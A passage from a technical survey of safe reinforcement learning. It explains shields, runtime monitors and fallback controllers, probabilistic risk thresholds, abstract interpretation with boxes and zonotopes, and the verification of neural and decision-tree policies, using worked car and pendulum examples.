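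For the car, B = 1 and T = 0.1. With no margin, the right-hand side for v = 1 and a = 1 is 1.42. The left-hand side is 2 at x = 9, where the action passes, and 1.4 at x = 9.3, where it fails. The step-by-step monitor gives the same results, but the largest safe acceleration at x = 9.3 is now about 0.91 instead of 0.45 because the physics here is continuous. A margin of 0.05 lowers it to about 0.47.

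Testing one formula takes very little computation, and the proof covers every moment between decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Most of the effort goes into the proof. Hunt and colleagues note that verifying systems of this kind is undecidable in theory and difficult in practice, so each new environment needs its own model and probably a lot of expert work.

Fulton and Platzer tested their monitor on a simulated car that could brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to a car in front. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The policy from ordinary learning crashed from 10,492 of them, while the policy learned with the monitor never crashed. But the policy learned with the monitor still drove poorly. It lost the leading car from 12,375 states and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary learning.

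The system also includes a model monitor, which checks after each step whether the observed motion fits the equations. If it doesn't, the proof no longer covers anything the agent does, including falling back on braking, so the agent may choose any action.

Hunt and colleagues apply the approach to agents that learn from images. An object detector, trained on artificial scenes built from one picture of each relevant object, supplies the positions the monitor needs. The monitor then replaces any unsafe action with a randomly drawn safe one. The agent entered no unsafe state in any of their four test environments. But the proof assumes that the detector is never wrong by more than a fixed distance. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists to verify this, and that bounded errors may not cover every way a detector can fail. For example, a detector might miss an obstacle entirely.

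### Monitors from continuous invariants

A third source is an invariant over continuous states, like the car's φ or the polynomial invariants of Zhu and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues use this approach. It needs no cells and allows continuous actions, and a computer can search for the invariant. But the fallback controller has to be simple enough to verify, and the invariant may be much smaller than the largest possible one.

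A monitor can also work without a precomputed invariant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes model predictive shielding, which checks during operation whether a backup controller could still recover from the next state. For the car, the monitor would simulate each proposed action followed by full braking and check where the car stops. The verdicts would be the same as with φ, since x' + D(v') is that stopping point. Each check takes longer than evaluating φ, but φ doesn't have to be found beforehand.

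### Allowing a small risk

Because a worst-case monitor can forbid too much, as Könighofer and colleagues warned, many finite-state shields permit actions whose risk stays below a threshold.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that adds such shields to standard training programs. The user supplies a model with transition probabilities, a safety property and a risk threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state, defined as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. If every action in a state exceeds it, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

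In a small grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 learned quickly and fell in only a few times. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept falling in throughout training. The library works on models that list every state individually, so for now it is limited to small state spaces.

A monitor with a threshold above zero does not guarantee that there will be no violations, and it needs the actual probabilities, whereas the worst-case monitor needs only P#. The threshold also limits only the risk of each action, and these risks add up over a run, as they do with a guarantee for each time step.

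*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three successive gambles, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The agent can skip the first two but not the last. Suppose a shield permits any action with a risk of at most 0.2. Taking either optional gamble and then only the mandatory one has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield permits both optional gambles. An agent that takes both ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that their shield provably enforces the threshold can therefore hold only for each action separately, not for a whole run.

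A more sophisticated shield can bound the risk of the whole run, but only by blocking some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues prove this with a second example, in which the probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can choose a safe action or a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side is acceptable, but one that chooses it on both sides is not. A shield that permits both the left-only and the right-only policy must allow the fatal action on both sides, so it also permits the unacceptable policy.

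When the agent is on the left and about to take the fatal action, the shield cannot observe what it would have done on the right. Blocking the action interferes with an acceptable policy, but permitting fatal actions on both sides lets the unacceptable policy through. A threshold of zero avoids this problem because any fatal action is then unacceptable, whatever the agent would do elsewhere.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that stay within the overall limit but would break it if they permitted any further policy. Many such shields exist for the same problem. In the coin example, one permits recklessness on the left and another permits it on the right, so someone has to decide which behaviour to favour.

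### Is a fixed shield too strict?

A shield built once, before learning starts, takes no account of what the agent has learned. Anderson and colleagues argue that this "one-size-fits-all" strategy can limit exploration and hold back performance.

A weak fallback controller can make the monitor block safe actions. Suppose the verified controller brakes at only half strength. From v = 1.1, the car would then need a distance of 1.265 to stop, compared with 0.66 under full braking. At x = 8.8 with v = 1, the monitor would block a = 1, because 8.9 + 1.265 is more than 10. With full braking as the fallback, the sum is 9.56 and the action is allowed. The danger is the same in both cases, and the monitor is stricter only because the fallback is worse. Anderson and colleagues address this by replacing the fallback controller and its invariant during training with better ones, each with its own proof.

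The objection does not apply to a maximally permissive shield, which never overrides a policy that is already safe. For worst-case safety, a shield is maximally permissive if it checks whether each action keeps the system inside the viability kernel, the largest control invariant set without unsafe states. If a policy π satisfies Safe(π), its reachable set is a control invariant set without unsafe states, so it lies inside the kernel. The monitor therefore never rejects π's actions. The winning region used by Alshiekh and colleagues is the finite counterpart of the kernel, and updating their shield during training would not help unless the model also changed.

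The car's φ falls slightly short of this standard because it leaves out the kernel's reversing states, so the monitor won't let a stationary car back away from the wall. A maximally permissive shield would allow it, with a fallback that brakes when the car moves forward and does nothing when it reverses. The restriction doesn't hurt performance in this task, because the quickest way to stop just short of the wall involves no reversing, but it could rule out the best policy in a parking task.

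The same caution applies to a theorem of Hunt and colleagues that the best policy under their shield is the best of all safe policies. They define a safe policy as one that takes only actions the monitor accepts, so if the monitor is too strict, the definition may exclude a better policy that is also harmless.

Even a maximally permissive shield can block actions that are safe in the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, the action would be dangerous in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, but that environment may not be the real one. If the real tank's outflow never dropped below 0.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, because the level could rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds. However well the agent had learned to control the tank, the shield would still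 forbid opening the valve until someone tightened the bounds in the model.

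## Abstract interpretation: checking infinitely many states at once

Proving that a set such as φ is an inductive invariant means checking one step of the fallback controller from infinitely many states. For the car, a few lines of algebra were enough to check them all. Anderson and colleagues needed a program that could do this check for ten different systems. They used abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing computer programs. The method encloses a set of states in a simple shape and computes with the shape instead of the states.

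### One step for a whole box

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable a lowest and a highest value. Suppose the car's position is between 4 and 5, its speed is between 1 and 2, and the agent may choose any acceleration from −1 to 1. After one step, the position is between 4.1 and 5.2 and the speed is between 0.9 and 2.1. These bounds take four additions to compute and hold for every state in the box and every action.

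Two maps connect boxes with sets of states. The expanding map γ takes a box b, which the computer stores as four numbers, to the set γ(b) of all states in it. The enclosing map α takes a set of states to the smallest box around it. Write F(S) for the set of all states that can follow a state in S. The program replaces F with a step function F# that takes boxes to boxes, and F# is sound if

F(γ(b)) lies inside γ(F#(b)), for every box b

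The tightest sound step function expands the box b into the set of states it represents, applies F to them, and encloses the results in the smallest possible box, which gives α(F(γ(b))). Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, points out that a computer generally can't carry out these steps directly. It needs an algorithm that gives the same box or a larger one. For the car, adding the lowest values together and the highest values together does this.

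Soundness carries over from one step to many. If b₀ encloses the starting states, then F#(b₀) encloses every state reachable in one step, F#(F#(b₀)) encloses every state reachable in two, and so on. If the first T boxes contain no unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps.

*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) distinguishes such over-approximations from under-approximations, which lie inside the true reachable set. Simulation gives an under-approximation, so it can reveal a danger but can't rule one out.

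### When the shape stops growing

Proving safety for unlimited time requires an inductive invariant. To look for one, the program starts with b₀ and repeatedly replaces the current box b with the smallest box that contains both b and F#(b). If F#(b) ever lies inside b, the program has reached a fixpoint, meaning that further rounds change nothing.

At a fixpoint, the box γ(b) contains the starting states. By soundness, F(γ(b)) lies inside γ(F#(b)), which lies inside γ(b), so no step leads out of the box. The program then only has to check that the box contains no unsafe state. If it contains none, γ(b) is an inductive invariant.

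The true reachable set is the smallest set that contains the starting states and is closed under F. Every fixpoint the program finds contains this set but may be much larger. The rounds may also never end, because the box can keep growing by ever smaller amounts. Programs handle this by widening, which means jumping to a larger box and testing whether it is closed under F.

### A car that settles, in boxes that grow

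Boxes can fail badly even on a harmless system. Remove the wall and the limits on acceleration, and measure x from the point where the car should stop. The controller a = −x − 2v pulls the car towards that point and damps its speed. The equations of motion become

x' = x + 0.1v

v' = −0.1x + 0.8v

Let A be the matrix of this system, with rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.8). Its only eigenvalue is 0.9, which occurs twice, and the position after n steps is

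xₙ = 0.9ⁿ⁻¹[(0.9 + 0.1n)x₀ + 0.1n·v₀]

The bracket grows with n, but the factor in front eventually shrinks faster, so the car always settles at x = 0. If x₀ and v₀ are both between −1 and 1, the car's largest possible distance from x = 0 after n steps is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹(0.9 + 0.2n). This rises to about 1.25 after five steps, then falls to 0.06 after 50.

Now repeat the calculation with boxes. Let r be the half-width of the box in x and w its half-width in v. Interval arithmetic gives

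r' = r + 0.1w

w' = 0.1r + 0.8w

The minus sign disappears because a range from −r to r stays the same when its sign changes. The new matrix, |A|, holds the absolute values of the entries of A. Its larger eigenvalue is 0.9 + √0.02, or about 1.04, so in the long run the box grows by about 4% a step.

| Step | Exact half-width in x | Half-width from repeated boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
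| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 2.72 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 9.18 |

The error first appears at step 2. After one step, the furthest position is 1.1, and only the car that started at x = 1 with v = 1 gets there. Its speed is now 0.7. The highest speed after one step is 0.9, reached by a car that started at x = −1 with v = 1 and is now at −0.9. The box records only that position can be up to 1.1 and speed up to 0.9, so it includes the corner (1.1, 0.9), a state that no car can be in. The next box has to cover whatever follows from that corner, including x = 1.19, and it adds more impossible corners.

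Specialists call this the wrapping effect. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) shows that a linear system avoids it, keeping repeated boxes as small as possible, exactly when multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values gives the same result as taking absolute values first. This holds if no matrix entry is negative, or if reversing the sign of some variables removes every minus sign. It fails for the car, because a higher speed raises the next position while a higher position lowers the next speed. Measuring speed in the opposite direction would only move the minus sign from one equation to the other.

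A better search for a box wouldn't help either, because the only bounded box closed under this controller is the single state of rest at x = 0. At the box's furthest position, a positive speed would carry the car outside, and at its nearest position, a negative speed would. A box allows the same speeds at every position, so it can contain only zero speed, and the only state that stays at zero speed is rest at x = 0. A box-based program therefore can't prove that this car stays within any fixed distance of its stopping point for all time, unless the car starts there at rest.

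### Shapes that keep the correlation

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every state of the form

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … , with each coefficient e between −1 and 1

The car's starting box is the zonotope with centre 0 and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear step multiplies each generator by A, which gives (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). The coefficient e₁ now affects both position and speed, so increasing it moves the car forward and slows it down, a correlation that the box lost. After 50 steps the generators are about (0.0338, −0.0286) and (0.0286, −0.0235). The half-width in x is 0.0338 + 0.0286 = 0.0624, which is exact.

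Boxes can also work here. *Reachability Analysis for a Class of Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Meslem and Martinez Molina, 2018) computes each box from the first one, using the matrix Aᵏ, instead of from the previous box. The method encloses each result only once, so the errors don't build up. Bounded disturbances contribute a separate sum. If gusts can change the car's speed by up to 0.01 per step, the uncertainty they add to its position settles at 0.1, while step-by-step boxes would still grow without limit. The method needs a linear system, so it can't directly handle a controller that switches between rules.

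*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) treats exactly the case in which A shrinks every state in the long run but |A| does not. Its remedy is to change the coordinates before drawing the box, using rotations and reflections derived from A. For the car, a slanted pair of coordinates is convenient, x and q = x + v. The equations then have no minus sign:

x' = 0.9x + 0.1q

q' = 0.9q

The starting states satisfy |x| ≤ 1 and |q| ≤ 2. A box in (x, q) coordinates is a parallelogram in (x, v) coordinates, and its half-width in x matches the exact value at every step.

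With this shape, the program can also prove safety for all time. After 13 steps, the half-widths are 0.99 in x and 0.51 in q, so the parallelogram lies inside the initial one. The parallelograms from steps 0 to 12 together form an inductive invariant. None of them extends beyond |x| = 1.25, so the system can never hit a wall 1.5 past the stopping point.

If a program instead merges the parallelograms into one at every round, its bound on x rises from 1 to 1.1, 1.19 and 1.271, and approaches 2 but never reaches it. Widening can jump to |x| ≤ 2 and |q| ≤ 2, which is closed because 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. But this invariant includes states beyond x = 1.5, so it doesn't prove that the car misses the wall.

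### Choosing a shape

Zonotopes suit the car's linear controller because it involves no switch or curve. Other systems need other operations, and each shape works well for some of them and poorly for others. The comparison below follows Althoff and colleagues.

| Shape | What the computer stores | What it handles well | What it loses or costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | A range for each variable | Almost everything cheaply, including cuts along an axis | All correlation between variables |
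| Zonotope | A centre and generators | Linear steps and added disturbances, both exact | A cut by an inequality, because the result is usually not a zonotope |
| Polyhedron | A list of linear inequalities | Cuts, which only add an inequality | Added disturbances, at a cost that can grow exponentially with the number of variables |
| Taylor model | A polynomial and an error interval | Curved sets and nonlinear motion | Cuts, and more computation per step |

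Cuts matter because many controllers switch rules. The braking controller switches at v = 0.1, so the analysis has to cut any set that straddles this speed in two and apply the right rule to each part. It can cut a polyhedron exactly, but it has to enclose each part of a cut zonotope in a new zonotope, which can add unreachable states.

When a system has disturbances, each step of a zonotope analysis is exact but adds generators, so a long analysis slows down. To limit the number of generators, programs replace some of them with fewer, larger ones, but this brings back the wrapping effect. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by tracking the starting set and the disturbances separately and adding them only to report a result.

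Nonlinear motion can bend a set so that it is no longer convex, and any convex shape that contains the set also includes the hollow. A Taylor model can follow the bend because it approximates a function by a polynomial and adds an interval wide enough to contain the error. For angles up to 0.2 radians, for example, sin θ is within 0.0000027 of θ − θ³/6. The straight line θ is off by up to 0.0013, about 500 times as much.

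### A failed proof does not show danger

Suppose the wall is 2 units past the settling car's stopping point. The step-by-step boxes touch it at step 13, where they reach x = 2.04, so the program can't prove safety even though the car never gets further than 1.25.

Such false alarms are a consequence of soundness. According to Cousot, the answers an abstract analysis gives are always correct, but it cannot answer every question. His example is a program that divides by X + 1 − Y, where X and Y are whole numbers. No reachable pair of values makes the divisor zero, but boxes and polyhedra also include the points between reachable pairs, so an analysis that uses them returns "unknown". An analysis that uses a different kind of shape, which records remainders after division, proves that the divisor is never zero.

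A better shape can turn an "unknown" result into a proof of safety, as the zonotope does for the car, but no shape works for every system. Althoff and colleagues note that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finite time whether a state is reachable. A program that always stops and never certifies a dangerous system as safe must therefore fail to prove some safe systems safe. Proving that a system is dangerous requires a concrete run that ends in an unsafe state.

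In safe exploration, a false alarm reduces performance but not safety. If the program can't prove a fallback controller safe, the agent uses a simpler one or a smaller invariant instead. Anderson and colleagues also put boxes around a controller's coefficients, so that one proof covers a whole range of controllers.

### The cost of verifying the network itself

If a program could verify the neural policy after every update, the agent could explore without a fallback controller. This was not feasible in 2020, when Anderson and colleagues reported that the best available verifiers could not verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Training updates the network thousands of times, and each update would need a new proof.

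Much of the difficulty comes from a network's individual units. A common unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z can be either positive or negative, the unit has two cases, and a network with 64 such units can have up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) combinations of cases. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, note that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large network. A controller also acts at every time step, so its cases multiply over an episode.

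A relaxed verifier avoids handling the cases separately by bounding each unit's output above and below with straight lines. For example, if z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. This line is easy to compute with, but at z = 0 it allows an output of 0.5 when the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate over the network's layers and the episode's steps. Manganaris and colleagues report that early attempts to combine networks with standard reachability software often had large over-approximation errors.

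Chaudhury and colleagues instead train the network so that a relaxed verifier can verify it. At each training iteration, a verifier called CROWN computes a box around the reachable states for every step of the episode. Training can adjust these boxes because their edges depend smoothly enough on the network's weights. The loss penalises boxes that overlap an obstacle, lie far from the goal, or have a large volume. A further term penalises change between boxes late in the episode, which encourages convergence to a fixpoint.

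In one test, a simulated unicycle had to get around two obstacles. A simple linear policy reached the goal and its sampled runs missed the obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one, so the verifier couldn't prove it safe. A network with 64 hidden units reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes stayed clear of both obstacles. In another test, two policies trained with different weights on volume behaved almost identically, but the one with the higher weight had much tighter boxes. How easy a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how it was trained, not only on how it behaves.

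The term for late boxes also worked. In one run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the latter is closed. If all boxes up to that point avoid the obstacles, the policy is safe for all time. The method also handled a quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps.

This is real progress in reducing the computation that verification takes, since the unicycle's training run included 20,000 rounds of it. The networks were small, though, and the starting states in the obstacle test varied by only 0.1 in each direction. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to learned models of the environment and to planning, and runs the calculation in parallel to speed it up. It still describes reachability analysis as a check typically done after training.

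Reducing the computation needed for verification isn't enough to make exploration safe. The penalties in the loss are soft, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that training may end with a policy that breaks the specification. Policies produced during training can break it too. This does no harm, because the program trains entirely on the model and never acts in the real environment, but it also learns nothing about rewards that only the real environment can reveal. An agent that explored with such a network would have to verify each updated policy before using it, and keep the last verified policy whenever the check failed.

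### Decision trees and counterexamples

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees as policies instead of neural networks. Each branch compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. Every leaf therefore corresponds to a box of states with a single action, so the relaxations that a network needs are unnecessary.

The verifier starts with a box around the starting states and cuts it along the boundaries of the leaves. It moves each piece one step, using the action of its leaf, and encloses the result in a new box. It drops any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action, because the larger piece already covers those states. Then it checks for unsafe states and repeats. It rounds all numbers outwards so that rounding errors can't invalidate a proof.

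The verifier can use zonotopes instead of boxes, which lets it compute linear moves exactly rather than approximately, but it must then approximate the cuts that boxes make exactly. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, because the trees there switch actions often and so make many cuts. They used zonotopes for MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, because its position and velocity are strongly coupled.

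When the verifier finds a piece that leaves the safe region, the program traces it back through its recorded actions, by 10 steps for CartPole and 200 for MountainCar, because retraining from a point where the policy has already failed would be useless. This gives a counterexample region, from which the current policy appears to be heading for failure. The program then trains the tree further with reinforcement learning, starting half of the episodes in counterexample regions and half in the usual starting states. The verifier checks the new tree, which replaces the old one only if it passes at least as many steps or, for MountainCar, if it is safe from more of the starting region.

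The trees that König and colleagues started with show why such targeted training is needed. In CartPole, the agent earns a reward for every step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves its track, so unsafe behavior lowers the score. Yet when they verified six policies with nearly perfect scores, none passed the full 200 steps. One policy failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a failure.

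On CartPole they ran the loop 48 times, from 24 starting policies, and the average number of steps verified as safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Without counterexamples, using only the usual starting states, the same loop reached at least 85.2. Roughly three quarters of the measured gain thus came from retraining and keeping only trees that verified at least as well. The counterexamples mainly saved time, since two rounds with them did as much as ten without. Their full benefit is hard to measure because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without, which makes both averages lower bounds.

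No CartPole tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. Earlier proofs for tree policies on this task had covered 10 steps. The longer proofs also came with a drop in the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suspect the score dropped because retraining episodes ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

MountainCar has no unsafe states in these tests, so "safe" means that the car provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 starting policies met this standard, and on average the verifier could prove it for only 55.7% of the starting region. After up to five rounds, the loop had produced a fully verified policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples, and the average score rose from 84 to 92.

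False alarms were rare on MountainCar. König and colleagues simulated the parts of the starting region that had no proof, and 98.6% of them contained a run that missed the goal. The use of boxes matters more on CartPole. Each step enlarges the boxes only slightly, but a box that barely crosses a leaf boundary produces an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate. The program divided the part of the starting region that led to the first failure into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the larger box had failed, so some of the original alarms came from the box shape rather than the policy.

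If the model is right, a finished tree needs no monitor or fallback controller for as many steps as its proof covers, whereas a shield has to stay in place for as long as the agent acts. But VESPA certifies the trained policy and does not restrict exploration during training. Its retraining is acceptable only in a simulator, because it deliberately starts episodes in states from which failure looks likely and lets the agent try actions there, with a penalty for entering an unsafe state (100 in CartPole).

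## Piecewise-linear shields

A decision tree used as the policy must both earn rewards and be simple enough to verify. In REVEL, Anderson and colleagues split these requirements between two controllers. A neural network earns the rewards, and only the fallback controller needs a proof. The fallback controller is piecewise-linear, so abstract interpretation can analyze it, and it can still imitate some of what the network has learned.

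### An ordered list of linear rules

A piecewise-linear controller is an ordered list of pairs (χ₁, g₁), …, (χₙ, gₙ). Each χᵢ is a condition made of linear inequalities in the state variables. Each gᵢ is a linear rule for the action, possibly with a constant added. The controller applies the first rule whose condition holds:

g(s) = g₁(s), if χ₁(s) holds

g(s) = g₂(s), if χ₂(s) holds and χ₁(s) does not

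…

g(s) = gₙ(s), if χₙ(s) holds and no earlier condition does

Together, the conditions must cover every state. They may overlap, because their order determines which rule applies. A piecewise-linear shield consists of a monitor and a fallback controller of this form. The braking controller has two rules: apply a = −1 if v ≥ 0.1, and apply a = −10v otherwise.

Linear rules reduce the computation needed for the analysis. Substituting a linear rule into a linear equation of motion gives another linear equation, as when a = −x − 2v turned the car's two equations into the matrix A. Zonotopes can represent the result of such a step exactly. A rule like a = −v² would put a square into the equation for speed, and the program would have to enclose a curved set at every step. Linear conditions also avoid approximation, because a plane cuts a polyhedron exactly into two smaller polyhedra.

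A single linear rule approximates most networks poorly, but adding pieces reduces the error. Suppose the network brakes with a = −v² at speeds between 0 and 1. The best single line, a = −v + 0.125, is off by up to 0.125. Using two lines, split at v = 0.5, reduces the maximum error to about 0.031, a quarter as much. Halving each piece again would divide the error by four again.

### Straight lines around curved physics

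Linear shield rules bring little benefit if the dynamics are nonlinear, so REVEL needs a worst-case model P# whose upper and lower bounds are also piecewise linear.

Take a pendulum whose angular velocity changes by ω' = ω + 0.1(sin θ + a), with θ in radians. Between θ = 0 and θ = 1 the sine curve bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line joining its end points and below any of its tangents. Choosing the tangent parallel to that line, and rounding outwards, gives

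0.841θ ≤ sin θ ≤ 0.842θ + 0.06, for θ from 0 to 1

The model then allows every ω' between ω + 0.1(0.841θ + a) and ω + 0.1(0.842θ + 0.06 + a). This adds an uncertainty of about 0.006 per step, which the analysis treats as an outside disturbance, such as wind. For angles from −1 to 0, the same bounds hold with the signs reversed, so two pieces cover the range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 shrinks the largest gap between the bounds from 0.06 to about 0.02, but gives the program more cases to handle.

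These bounds enclose the true curve, whereas the polynomial approximations that Zhu and colleagues used for their pendulum only come close to it. The bounds hold only on their own interval, so the model needs additional bounds for any values the angle could take outside it.

Products of two variables are harder to bound. The sideways motion of a car, for example, depends on its speed times the sine of its heading. If two quantities p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest bounds of this kind on pq over the whole square are max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). At p = q = 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Tightening them requires cutting the square into smaller boxes.

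Two reviewers of Anderson and colleagues' paper asked how to specify P# in the experiments, but the paper doesn't print the bounds it used.

### Turning a trained network into a new shield

From time to time during training, REVEL replaces the shield with one that imitates the improved network more closely. Anderson and colleagues call this operation projection, because it maps a policy that is too complicated to verify to a nearby one in the piecewise-linear class. It starts from the current shield, which already has a proof, and proceeds as follows:

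1. Choose one region of the current fallback controller, with its rule gᵢ.
2. Cut the region in two with a plane.
3. On each side, fit a new linear rule that imitates the network as closely as possible while remaining provably safe.
4. Put the two new rules in place of gᵢ. Keep the new controller if it imitates better than the best one so far.
5. After the last cut, compute an invariant φ for the whole controller.

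Both sides of the cut use gᵢ at first, so the new controller initially behaves exactly like the old one. Its actions change only as step 3 adjusts the two rules. Step 4 discards the cut if it turns out to be useless.

Step 4 measures how closely the fallback controller imitates the network, not the size of the invariant, which determines how much freedom the agent has. Better imitation can shrink the invariant. For the car driving at the wall, full braking already gives the largest possible invariant among states with v ≥ 0. A new fallback controller that brakes more gently, like the network, would imitate it better but leave the agent less freedom. Where the first fallback controller is weak, a better imitation may well have a larger invariant too, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

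### Proving a whole box of controllers at once

Step 3 is the difficult one. Ordinary imitation would use gradient descent, making small changes to the rule's coefficients in the direction that most reduces the difference from the network's actions. Any of these changes could make the rule unsafe. Checking each new rule would detect the problem but would not identify a safe alternative.

Before each gradient step, REVEL draws a box around the current coefficients and uses abstract interpretation to try to prove every controller in the box safe at once. If the proof fails, it trims the box and tries again. Once the proof succeeds, it takes the step. If the step ends outside the box, REVEL moves the coefficients back to the nearest point inside. It then draws a new box around them and repeats until the rule stops improving.

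The car that settles at x = 0 shows how this works. Its controller was a = −x − 2v. Write it as

a = −k₁x − k₂v

and let k₁ lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and k₂ anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. Suppose that x is between 0.8 and 1 and v is between 0 and 0.5. The next position x + 0.1v is between 0.8 and 1.05, whatever the coefficients are. For the speed, collect the terms in v:

v' = (1 − 0.1k₂)v − 0.1k₁x

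The factor in front of v is between 0.79 and 0.81, so the first term is between 0 and 0.405. The second term is between −0.11 and −0.072, so the next speed is between −0.11 and 0.333. The single controller with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 would give a range of −0.1 to 0.32, so covering infinitely many controllers instead of one widens the range only slightly.

How the program arranges the calculation matters more. If it first bounds the action, it finds that a lies between −2.15 and −0.72, and adding 0.1a to v then gives a speed between −0.215 and 0.428. This range is nearly 50% wider because the calculation lets the v in the action and the v in the equation of motion vary independently, although they are the same number.

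The same box of coefficients also has a proof for unlimited time. With the slanted coordinate q = x + v, the equations give

|x'| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.1|q|

|q'| ≤ 0.02|x| + 0.91|q|

If |x| and |q| are at most 2, then |x'| is at most 2 and |q'| is at most 1.86, so the parallelogram that was closed under the original controller is closed under every controller in the box. If the car starts with a position and speed between −1 and 1, none of these controllers ever takes it more than 2 units past its stopping point. This holds even if k₁ and k₂ change over time, as long as they stay inside the box.

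The proof can fail for a larger box. With k₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 and k₂ from 1.5 to 2.5, the second bound becomes 0.1|x| + 0.95|q|, which can reach 2.1, so the parallelogram is no longer closed. If REVEL trimmed each range to half its width, the bound would be 0.05|x| + 0.925|q|, or at most 1.95, and the proof would succeed. In the worst case, trimming leaves only the current controller, which is still safe, but the imitation stops improving.

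A gradient step from k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 can use the smaller box, where k₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and k₂ from 1.9 to 2.1. For simplicity, this example uses one sampled state, x = 1 with v = 0.5, where the linear rule gives a = −2 and the network is assumed to give −2.4. To first order, the squared difference between these actions falls by 0.8 per unit increase in k₁ and by 0.4 per unit increase in k₂. With a step size of 0.25, the new coefficients would be k₁ = 1.2 and k₂ = 2.1. Since 1.2 is outside the box, REVEL would set k₁ to 1.1 and keep k₂ at 2.1. The difference in action shrinks from 0.4 to 0.25, and the new rule needs no further proof. The next box, with k₁ from 1.0 to 1.2 and k₂ from 2.0 to 2.2, also passes the test, so the search can continue in the same direction.

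This procedure needs proofs only along the path of the gradient steps, so it never has to find the full set of safe controllers, which can have a complicated shape. The boxes form a thin strip through the space of coefficients. If k₁ and k₂ could each be anything from 0 to 5, the two boxes above would cover less than 0.3% of the possibilities. With eight coefficients, one box of the same width would cover less than one part in 100 billion.

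However, the search is local. If unsafe controllers lie between the current controller and a much better safe one, a path of safe boxes may never reach the better one. The search also depends on a precise analysis, because false alarms make the boxes smaller and the steps shorter.

### What must hold where regions meet

Proofs for individual rules don't automatically add up to a proof for the whole list. Suppose the settling car can use either of two rules:

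a = −4x − 0.5v (a stiff pull towards x = 0)

a = −x − 0.5v (a soft pull)

Either rule is harmless by itself. If the car starts at rest at x = 1, it overshoots the stopping point by about 0.93 under the stiff rule and 0.52 under the soft one, and later swings are shorter. The swings grow under an ordered list that applies the stiff rule when the car is moving towards x = 0 and the soft rule when it is moving away, because the stiff rule speeds the car up on the way in and the soft rule brakes it too gently on the way out. After 22 steps the car is 1.47 past the stopping point, and each later swing is nearly 50% longer than the one before. The car would therefore hit a wall 1.2 past the stopping point under the combination, but not under either rule alone.

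So condition 3 of an inductive invariant has to hold for the whole list. From every state in φ, the rule for that state's region must lead back into φ, though not necessarily into the same region.

Step 3 of REVEL changes the rules on both sides of the new plane. If the proof for the left side assumed the old rule on the right, it would no longer apply once the right side changed. Anderson and colleagues don't explain how their proofs handle paths that cross a plane. One sound approach would be to change one side at a time, with the rest of the controller fixed in its latest form. Another would be to verify the finished controller as a whole and return to the old shield if verification fails.

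Zhu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using the invariants to select the rule, as in their program for the Duffing oscillator. The conditions are then as complicated as the invariants, which are polynomials of degree 4 in most of their examples. Planes take less computation to evaluate, but they don't provide the same guarantee, as the example of the two springs shows.

### How many pieces, and where the first ones come from

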